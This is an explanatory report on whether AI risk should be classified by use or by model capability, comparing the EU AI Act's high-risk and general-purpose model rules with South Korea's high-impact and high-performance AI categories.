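# Classifying AI risk by use or by model capability

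## What a risk classification sorts, and by what

A risk classification is a rule that sorts AI into classes and attaches duties to each class. Governments write such rules into law, and AI companies write them into their safety policies, so that the heaviest duties fall where the danger is greatest. These rules sort mainly by use or by capability. A use-case tier is a risk level given to an AI system based on the purpose or field in which people use it, such as hiring or policing. A capability category is a risk class given to a model based on what it can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, regardless of what people use it for.

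The European Union's AI Act classifies risk by both use and capability. In an October 2026 update to its briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's research service wrote that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The Act judges a system's risk mostly by what people use it for.

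The method is older than AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers wanted to focus limited regulatory effort where it was most needed and leave the rest of industry alone. Food safety and banking regulators also adopted it. Fry borrows a list of the regulator's tasks from legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: define what is at risk and for whom, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources.

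### The four parts

Fry's example of European meat inspection clearly shows the four parts of a classification: a thing to sort (an animal or carcass), a test (the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*), a harm to prevent (food poisoning) and a duty that follows from a bad result (a further examination). AI law has the same four parts, but legislators have to argue about each one. They may sort models, systems, uses or companies. The two classes at the centre of the EU Act compare as follows.

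| Part | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thing sorted | The system | The model |
| Test | Does it have a listed use or a safety function? | Do its capabilities match those of the most advanced models? |
| Harm to prevent | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable models |
| Main duties | Risk management, a conformity assessment before sale, registration | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

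A classification works badly when the entity a rule governs does not fit the outcome the rule is meant to bring about. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call these the regulatory target and the regulatory objective. They argue that general-purpose models make poor targets because no single objective covers all their uses. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and each use raises a different worry (discrimination, unsuitable content, invented case law). The uses share technical features, such as the size of the model, but these are poor proxies for most of the harms. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules should aim at uses and impacts.

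The argument is strong against a model-level rule that tries to prevent every harm at once, but weaker against one with a narrow objective. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of property on which a law might set a threshold: the developer (its number of employees, say), the cost of development, the model's performance, and its impact, such as how many commercial users depend on it. The choice depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to discourage misuse of particular dangerous abilities, the report considers it appropriate to sort models by test results for those abilities. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a survey of US AI policy, reaches the compatible conclusion that a law is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

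### Models, systems and who answers for them

An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product that someone builds around it, with an interface, tools and permissions. These definitions are not fully settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other institutions. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under the final text of the EU AI Act, which the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such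 as a user interface.

That line affects who has which duties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the Act, defines a provider as someone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds a recruitment tool on it, and a bank uses the tool to shortlist applicants. The first company is the provider of a model, the second is the provider of a system, and the bank is a deployer. The duties in a use-case tier fall mainly on the toolmaker and the bank, while those in a capability category fall on the company that trained the model.

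Sun and colleagues give two cases in which the boundary between model and system mattered. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because system-level components they had added had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used in training, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. Those disclosures changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

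*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) distinguishes a use case, which is a domain such as hiring and promotion, from a use, a specific problem such as analysing videos of applicants' interviews. Laws generally list domains, so a single tier can hold tools that differ a good deal in how much harm they can do.

### From a source of risk to a risk

Under the Act, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Neither a field of use nor a capability is a risk in that sense. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk, and says that risk arises from a capability together with the behaviour of attackers and the weaknesses of real-world systems. A model that can find flaws in software does no damage until someone uses it to attack,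 say, an unpatched hospital network. Likewise, using AI in hiring can lead to unfair rejections, but how many occur depends on the tool and on the people who check its output.

A simple formula keeps the pieces apart:

**R = Σ P(u) × P(H | u, c, s) × S(u)**

The sum runs over every possible use *u*. P(u) is the chance that someone uses the model that way, P(H | u, c, s) is the chance of harm given the use, the model's capability *c* and the safeguards *s* around it, and S(u) is the severity of the harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a method with much the same structure. It breaks a scenario into how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage results.

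A use-case tier groups AI systems by their use, *u*, regardless of the underlying model's capability, *c*, so a recruitment tool falls in the same tier whether it runs on a small statistical model or the most capable model in the world. A capability category instead groups models by *c*, however they are used.

An invented example compares the expected harm from two uses of a model over a year. Somebody is certain to use it for hiring, with a 20 per cent chance of a harm of size 5, which adds 1 to the total whether the model is weak or strong. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to try to make a pathogen, with a harm of size one million if the attempt succeeds. A weak model gives the attempt a one in 10,000 chance of success, which adds 0.1, while a strong model gives it a one in 100 chance, which adds 10. The total is 1.1 for the weak model and 11 for the strong one,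 but under a law that covered only hiring, the risk counted would be 1 for both.

Real estimates are much less reliable than this. The factors are not independent, since a more capable model also attracts new uses. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence anyway, rarely with justification. Drawing on Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact. If so, the formula will not yield a trustworthy number for them, though it still shows which factor a given class leaves free to vary.

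Crossing the strength of the model with the place where people put it gives four cases.

| | Harmless place | Critical place |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | A spam filter. Neither basis catches it. | A small model that sets the pressure at a waterworks. A use-case tier can catch it. |
| **Strong model** | A leading model that suggests recipes. A capability category can catch it. | A leading model with an operator's permissions on a power grid. Both can catch it. |

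The waterworks shows under-inclusion, where a capability category misses something that poses the risk it is meant to cover. Whether the recipe service shows over-inclusion, where a category covers something that does not pose the risk, depends on whether the model behind it can be used outside that harmless setting. The category applies to the model rather than the service, and the same model may be answering quite different requests from other customers.

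### Catastrophe, and two ways to miss it

A sum of this kind treats a frequent small harm and a very rare enormous one as equal if probability times size is the same for both. In the example, the strong model's 10 points represent a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss of a million. Most people would want to know about that chance separately, and laws on the most capable models single out such losses.

A workable definition of catastrophe is mass death, or damage of comparable scale that is hard to reverse. Some legal definitions are broader. Jackson and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the developers of the most capable models, as covering risks that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost companies more than $1 billion, all of it recovered within a year, would meet that financial threshold but not the first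 definition. The EU's "systemic risk" is broader still, with examples ranging from major accidents and chemical, biological and nuclear threats to the spread of false or discriminatory content.

A classification scheme can miss a catastrophe because its test cannot detect the danger. A test based only on the provider's stated purpose will pass a general assistant that one customer in a million uses to make a pathogen, and a test based only on capability will pass a small model used at a waterworks. Adding more purposes to the first test or more capabilities to the second would help little.

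In other cases the test would work, but legislators chose not to apply it. The EU Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators settled this exclusion in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law. The Act also does not generally cover research and testing before a model or system goes on the market. Leaving a use off a list is a similar choice. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU added systems that control digital infrastructure or pollution, along with some insurance systems, to the draft list of high-risk uses, and removed crime analytics by the police. These changes did not alter the basis of sorting. If legislators could cover a danger by deleting an exclusion or adding a use to a list, its absence is a poor argument against sorting by use or by capability as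 such.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The Act was first drafted to classify AI systems by use alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal in April 2021, and the Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* described the framework as focused on the "specific utilisation" of AI systems. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) cites the Commission's estimate that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications. The proposal required companies that supplied ready-trained models only to cooperate, as appropriate, with the firms that built systems on them. This requirement was reasonable enough for the models the Commission mostly had in mind, which did one narrow job such as classifying images.

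General-purpose models did not fit the AI Act's classification by use, and the member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, first tried to keep them out. In 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, the Council added an Article 52a. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains that, under this article, the Act would apply to general-purpose AI only when someone marketed or used it for a specific application that the Act covered. France's presidency then extended certain high-risk obligations to general-purpose AI that might serve a high-risk use. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency, was still tied to high-risk uses. Kutterer points out that a model provider could escape regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms.

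OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only days before, and by January it had more than 100 million users. The Parliament was moving more slowly and had time to react. Its position of June 2023 required developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. In the political agreement of 8 December 2023, negotiators created a category of systemic risk, which they presumed a model belonged to if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10^25. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, the Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

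Kutterer does not think this abandoned the risk-based approach, since systemic risks by their nature are not confined to one application, but does see a problem with the definitions. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger that smaller models already pose may therefore not count as systemic, even if it grows. Kutterer's example is OpenAI's list of risks for GPT-4, most of which had already appeared in smaller predecessors.

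The Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect first, in February 2025. The chapter on models, which was added to the Act late, followed in August 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

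## The EU's high-risk uses and the test of intended purpose

Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the definition in Article 3(12). The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse does not make a system high-risk, but providers of high-risk systems must plan for it.

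The earlier example of the company that trained a language model and the toolmaker that built a recruitment product on it shows how much a system's risk classification depends on its intended purpose. Suppose the first company also sells its model to the public as a general chatbot for writing, summarising and answering questions. The toolmaker's product reads job applications, scores each applicant and gives recruiters a ranked list. The model has the same abilities in both products.

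### Banned practices

Article 5 is the first provision to check, because no safeguard makes a banned practice lawful. Most of its entries describe a use. Nobody may sell or use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, to build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A few entries also depend on results. For example, the ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether or not anyone intended them to.

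In 2026 the Parliament and the Council added a ban that depends less on stated purpose. It covers systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it, whatever purpose it advertises, if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It is a small part of the Act, but it shows legislators basing a rule on what a system can readily do, within the chapter on uses.

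Neither product in the example is banned as described. If the chatbot also made images, its provider would need those safeguards. If the recruitment tool inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it would probably break the rule against inferring emotions at work, since the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly.

### Safety components of regulated products

A system that is not banned can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under Article 6(1), where the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. Software that sets the dose in an insulin pump would be a clear case, because the pump is a medical device that needs an outside check and a wrong dose can kill.

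The 2026 amendment narrowed this part of the test. Systems that serve only convenience, performance optimisation, quality control or similar purposes no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. An outside assessment no longer counts towards the test if a product needs it only because of, say, radio interference that poses no danger to health or safety. In the insulin pump, software that adjusts screen brightness would normally fall outside the high-risk class, but it might fall within it if a failure could darken the screen and hide an alarm.

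Annex I also has two sections, and the high-risk duties apply in the ordinary way only to products under Section A. For products under Section B, Article 2(2) leaves only a few of the Act's provisions in force, so the detailed safety rules have to come from the law on the product itself. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B because applying both laws together might have led to overlaps. An industrial robot's safety software can therefore meet the definition of high-risk even though most of the AI Act's duties do not apply to it directly.

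The chatbot and the recruitment tool are not parts of regulated products, so neither becomes high-risk in this way.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The other way into the class is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
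- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission wrote its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies and national authorities apply Article 6. The guidelines treat the specific uses under each heading as a closed list, so a system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, for example, but not those that assess only companies. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip falls outside the biometrics entry, but it falls inside if it also checks the face against a criminal database. An accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering falls outside the law-enforcement area because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations,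 not acting for the police.

In each of these pairs, the technology and the chance of a mistake could be identical. The pairs differ in whose interests the output affects and what those people could lose. Tiers based on use case are well suited to capturing this kind of difference.

The listed uses include recruitment, which covers targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. One European Commission example, very close to the toolmaker's product, is a system that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a list of the top five candidates. The system is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's class, because the system's intended purpose stays the same.

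The toolmaker also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the product into separate modules that extract skills, compare them with the job and sort the results, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a listed purpose. It also expects the provider to classify the system before putting it on the market, so classification does not depend on someone first being unfairly rejected.

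### Exceptions, and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system does not materially influence a decision and meets one of four conditions. The first three are that it performs a narrow procedural task, that it improves the result of work a human has already completed, and that it prepares for a later assessment. The fourth is that it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.

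Some uses of AI in recruitment are high-risk and others are not. The table lists five tasks that a single language model could do or help with, and shows how the European Commission's draft classifies each one.

| Purpose of the product | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for an employer | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and influences who advances |
| Booking interviews | Exempt | It handles logistics and plays no part in selection |
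| Organising CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It arranges information without judging applicants |
| Improving an applicant's own CV | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's selection process |
| Flagging discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use | It does not recruit or select anyone |

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can later overrule the provider, and can penalize it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, but it does not want a separate assessment of risk added to them. On its reading, a system that meets one of the conditions may be exempt from the high-risk class even though some risk remains, while a system that meets none is still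 high-risk even if its provider has good evidence that it is harmless.

An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exception and is always high-risk. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. The rule applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a shop that profiles customers to recommend shoes.

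The draft applies the rule strictly. In one example, a company uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from past patterns, a task that could qualify for an exception. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exception is unavailable, even though the system profiles the recruiters rather than the applicants.

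The toolmaker's product does not qualify for an exemption from the high-risk category. It scores applicants, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and it evaluates their suitability from personal data, which is profiling. The toolmaker must therefore meet the duties for high-risk systems. It is harder to determine whether the chatbot's provider must meet them too.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

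Suppose the bank in the earlier example cancels its subscription to the recruitment tool, and a manager instead pastes 200 applications into the general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The applicants face about the same risk as before, perhaps a greater one, because nobody has tested the chatbot for this job.

Article 25(1) covers such changes. According to the European Commission's summary, a deployer or other third party can become subject to a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The third case expressly includes general-purpose systems. If the chatbot was not high-risk when the bank bought it, the bank may now have a provider's obligations.

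This puts the duty on the party that chose the use, and the chatbot company may not know that its customer is ranking applicants. But the bank is poorly placed to do a provider's work, because it did not train the model and probably cannot inspect it. The manager may not realise that a few lines of instruction have changed anyone's legal position. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

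### The presumption about general-purpose systems

The draft guidelines on classification could put responsibility back on the chatbot's provider. Under paragraph 12, if the provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for a wide range of contexts and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem those uses part of the system's intended purpose. The system then qualifies as high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

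A provider cannot keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class with a line in its terms of service if the rest of its material contradicts that line. For example, if the terms prohibit recruitment decisions but an advertisement shows a manager sorting CVs with the chatbot, the exclusion would fail. The provider would have to describe the limit clearly and concretely in all its material.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the standard for rebutting it may be high. Many providers already advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

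BSA, a trade association for business software companies, objects in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs together would effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose AI systems. It says providers may be unable to see or control what their customers do, and it wants a customer who chooses a high-risk use to be responsible under Article 25. It also asks for examples of contract terms and product documents that would be enough to exclude such a use.

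Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, thinks this misstates the draft. Dantas sits on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, and points out that paragraph 12 covers a system if its provider sells it for any purpose without real limits, not merely because it is capable of a high-risk task. The provider can comply or build a version that blocks the listed uses. Dantas adds that companies have already trained models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so they cannot claim that they are unable to constrain the models.

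Dantas has the better reading of the text. The general-purpose category remains available to providers that exclude the listed uses, and the Commission writes elsewhere in the draft that a tendering system is not high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate self-employed people's offers. The comparison with weapons is weaker, because refusals of that kind are imperfect and ranking applicants takes the same skills as comparing any other documents. A filter strict enough to stop the bank's manager might also stop an applicant who wants help with a CV, a use the draft does not treat as high-risk. BSA's request for worked examples therefore seems reasonable, even if its main objection goes too far.

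Paragraph 12 also fits awkwardly with Article 25, whose rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the Commission treats recruitment as part of the chatbot's purpose from the start, the bank has arguably not changed that purpose, so it remains a deployer and the chatbot company has the provider's duties. If the company had carefully excluded recruitment, the bank would have those duties instead. The wording of a sales page could therefore determine who must test the chatbot for bias against applicants.

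The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a privacy-software company, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

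Whatever the final text says, the presumption can only cover uses already listed in Annex III. It treats those uses as intended purposes when a provider has failed to exclude them. For a general chatbot, that could mean recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The presumption does not cover helping somebody make a pathogen, however capable the model is, because that is not an Annex III use.

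Classifying a chatbot as high-risk because of recruitment might indirectly cover some dangerous requests, since Article 9 would then require its provider to consider risks to health and safety under reasonably foreseeable misuse. But that duty would depend on how the company marketed the chatbot. If the company convincingly excluded recruitment and the other listed uses, the duty would no longer apply, even though the model would be just as able to help with a pathogen. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models address that danger based on capability.

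### How the list can change

The Commission can add or modify uses in Annex III without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure made under powers the legislators have given it. Article 7 requires that the systems be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas and that their risk be at least as great as that of systems already on the list.

The Commission must consider eleven criteria when it judges the risk, including the harm already done, how many people a system could affect, how autonomously it acts, whether people can opt out of its results, whether a bad outcome is reversible, and the benefits of using it. Some of these have little to do with a field of use. Autonomy, for example, is closer to a property of the system, although here it only helps to decide which uses belong on the list.

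The requirement to stay within the eight areas is the firmer limit. The Commission could add another kind of recruitment software if the risk were comparable, but adding a ninth area, such as research on pathogens, would take an amendment by the Parliament and the Council. Systems in a new area would still be classified by intended purpose, so the area would cover a product sold to laboratories for designing viruses but not a general chatbot whose provider had excluded that use.

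The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if the systems no longer pose a significant risk and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also change the four exceptions in Article 6(3), but only with concrete and reliable evidence. It must review the list each year, and it used the consultation on the draft guidelines to collect suggestions.

### The case for a fixed list, and Ebers's criticism

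The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that this structure is not really based on risk, because legislators decided in advance which typical uses were dangerous and nobody assesses whether a particular system is. He thinks this leads to too much regulation in some places and too little in others. For example, a tool that only removes duplicate records can fall under a listed use, while an AI health product that is not legally a medical device may escape the high-risk class despite real risks to patients. Ebers also doubts that the Commission can update the list as fast as the technology changes.

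The complaint about harmless tools is somewhat weaker now that duplicate detection is a standard example of a narrow procedural task, because such a tool can usually leave the high-risk class. Its provider still has to document the exemption and register the system, but this is much less work than meeting the full duties. The health product is a better example, because the exceptions can only remove systems from the class and cannot add a dangerous system whose use isn't listed.

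Ebers finds the evidence behind the list thin as well. Article 7 sets criteria for changing Annex III, but neither the Act nor its accompanying documents explain how those criteria were applied to choose the original areas. The Commission relied heavily on public consultation to prepare the proposal and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council proposed further uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are largely a political compromise.

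The main argument for a fixed list is predictability. A toolmaker can look up recruitment in Annex III before writing any code, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can look it up too. If every provider had to estimate the probability and severity of harm, companies with similar products could reach opposite answers, and so could regulators in different countries. The European Commission also argues in its draft that a closed list keeps the rules targeted, spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens, and gives a classification the same effect throughout the EU.

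In practice, the list is less predictable than this suggests. The draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages. DLA Piper expects borderline cases to remain, especially over whether a tool "materially influences" a decision, since a tool sold as decision support may in practice determine who gets an interview. Still, whether software influences hiring is a narrower question than how dangerous it is, and a court is better equipped to answer it.

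Predictability is a reason to have a list and publish it in advance, but it does not answer the point about evidence, because an arbitrary list would be just as predictable. The Commission could meet much of Ebers's criticism without changing the legal test. It could explain what evidence supports each use on the list, and apply the same standard when it adds or removes one.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

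Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but that looks like a mistake, because the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) refers to the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official legal record, identifies as the date of signature. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

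One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the bodies missed both dates. By late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The toolmaker can already work out that its product will be high-risk, but it does not yet have most of the detailed standards for how to comply.

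## High-impact AI in South Korea and risk tiers in Brazil

While the EU's high-risk duties are on hold, South Korea's rules for a similar class are already in force. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The president signed the decree that fills in the act's details just one day earlier, according to *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the ministry's notices and guidelines rank below the decree and that the guidelines are not binding. Yet much of the detail on what counts as high-impact is only in the guidelines.

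### A listed field and a significant effect

High-impact AI means AI systems that people use in a listed field and that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten fields:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
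- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
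- assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

Other Korean laws define the scope of several entries. Energy supply, for example, has the meaning given in the Energy Act. The entry on hiring and loans is more open-ended because it names these only as examples. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column for the news site iNews24, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo thinks that staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could also fall under it. He also warns companies not to confuse the field in which they use AI with their own industry. A car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is using it in the hiring field.

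An eleventh entry lets the government add other fields by presidential decree if they have a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights. This power is wider than the European Commission's, which is limited to the eight areas of Annex III. The Korean government could, for example, add pathogen research without going back to the National Assembly.

A system used in a listed field is high-impact only if its effects could also be serious enough. Andrew Eichen, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that under the guidelines the company assesses this in a second step. The criteria differ by sector. For medical devices, the assessment depends on the product's class under a separate law on digital medical products. For decisions about individuals, it depends partly on whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes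 the person's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. Lee Geun-woo compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in CVs, which only helps the people who read them, while the other scores and ranks applicants, which in effect decides who is rejected.

The guidelines differ most from the EU rules in the weight they give to human review. If a person with the proper authority examines the substance of the output and makes the final decision, the system is generally not high-impact, though in some sectors human review is not part of the test. The toolmaker's ranking of job applicants is high-risk in the EU even if recruiters can overrule it. In South Korea, it might not be high-impact at an employer whose recruiters read every application, but might be at one whose recruiters accept the list without checking it.

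This follows the actual risk more closely than the EU's test does, because careful review lowers the chance of harm. But it makes the classification harder to predict and to check. The toolmaker cannot know at the time of sale how carefully its customers will read the applications, and customers have a reason to overstate their care. Lee Geun-woo doubts that a human name on the approval line would be enough where staff copy the AI's ranking. An interface with only an "approve" button might even serve as evidence that the review was a formality.

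### Self-classification and light penalties

Article 33 requires a company to check whether its AI is high-impact before providing it. Lee Geun-woo advises companies that conclude that their AI is not high-impact to keep their reasons in writing, since otherwise they cannot prove that they checked. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry for confirmation, but the ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court.

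If the system is high-impact, the company must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision, keep records for five years, and explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible. Eichen notes that these duties fall on both the developer and the company that uses the AI to serve customers, whereas the EU places most of the burden on the provider. Someone who incorporates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system also becomes a developer.

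The penalties are small, with fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The duties have applied since January, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines companies. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, mentions an exception for serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials initially knew of no domestic service covered by the high-impact rules. They described the high-impact class as fully automated systems in critical sectors, and said it could later include self-driving vehicles of level 4 or above, which need no human driver within set conditions.

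That is a surprising result for a list that covers hospitals, power supply, loans and hiring. It can only be right if a person actually makes the final decision wherever a listed use could do serious harm. Officials have probably not checked this, because companies classify their own systems. The statement is better evidence of how narrowly the government reads the second step than of how Korean companies use AI. The government does not appear to have withdrawn the statement or named a high-impact service since.

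### High-performance AI

The Act has a separate class for the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. The ministry calls them high-performance AI, and Article 32 sets out their safety duties. Under Article 24 of the enforcement decree, a model must meet three conditions to fall into this class. Shin & Kim list them as training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, the use of cutting-edge technology, and a likelihood of widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Eichen gives the same conditions, except that he includes effects on life and safety in the third. Short summaries of the law often mention only the compute threshold.

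Baker Botts described the September 2025 drafts as covering models above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. Shin & Kim's account of the final decree does not include designation as an alternative to exceeding the threshold.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's. Unlike in the EU, passing it does not create a presumption that a model belongs to the class, because the model must still meet the other two conditions. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside the class even if tests show that it can help make a pathogen. Such a strict minimum is risky because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

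The duties for a model that qualifies address catastrophic risk much more directly than those for high-impact AI. According to Eichen, the developer must look for systemic risks, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using methods that include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm. People independent of the development and business teams must assess the risks. The developer must send the ministry its documentation within three months of finding that the model qualifies, and must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Examples of incidents range from the exposure of personal data to loss of control over the system.

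Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the same system can fall into both classes and so carry both sets of duties. A leading model that ran part of a power grid without human review could fall into both.

In January 2026, however, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the test. This is hard to reconcile with a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3.

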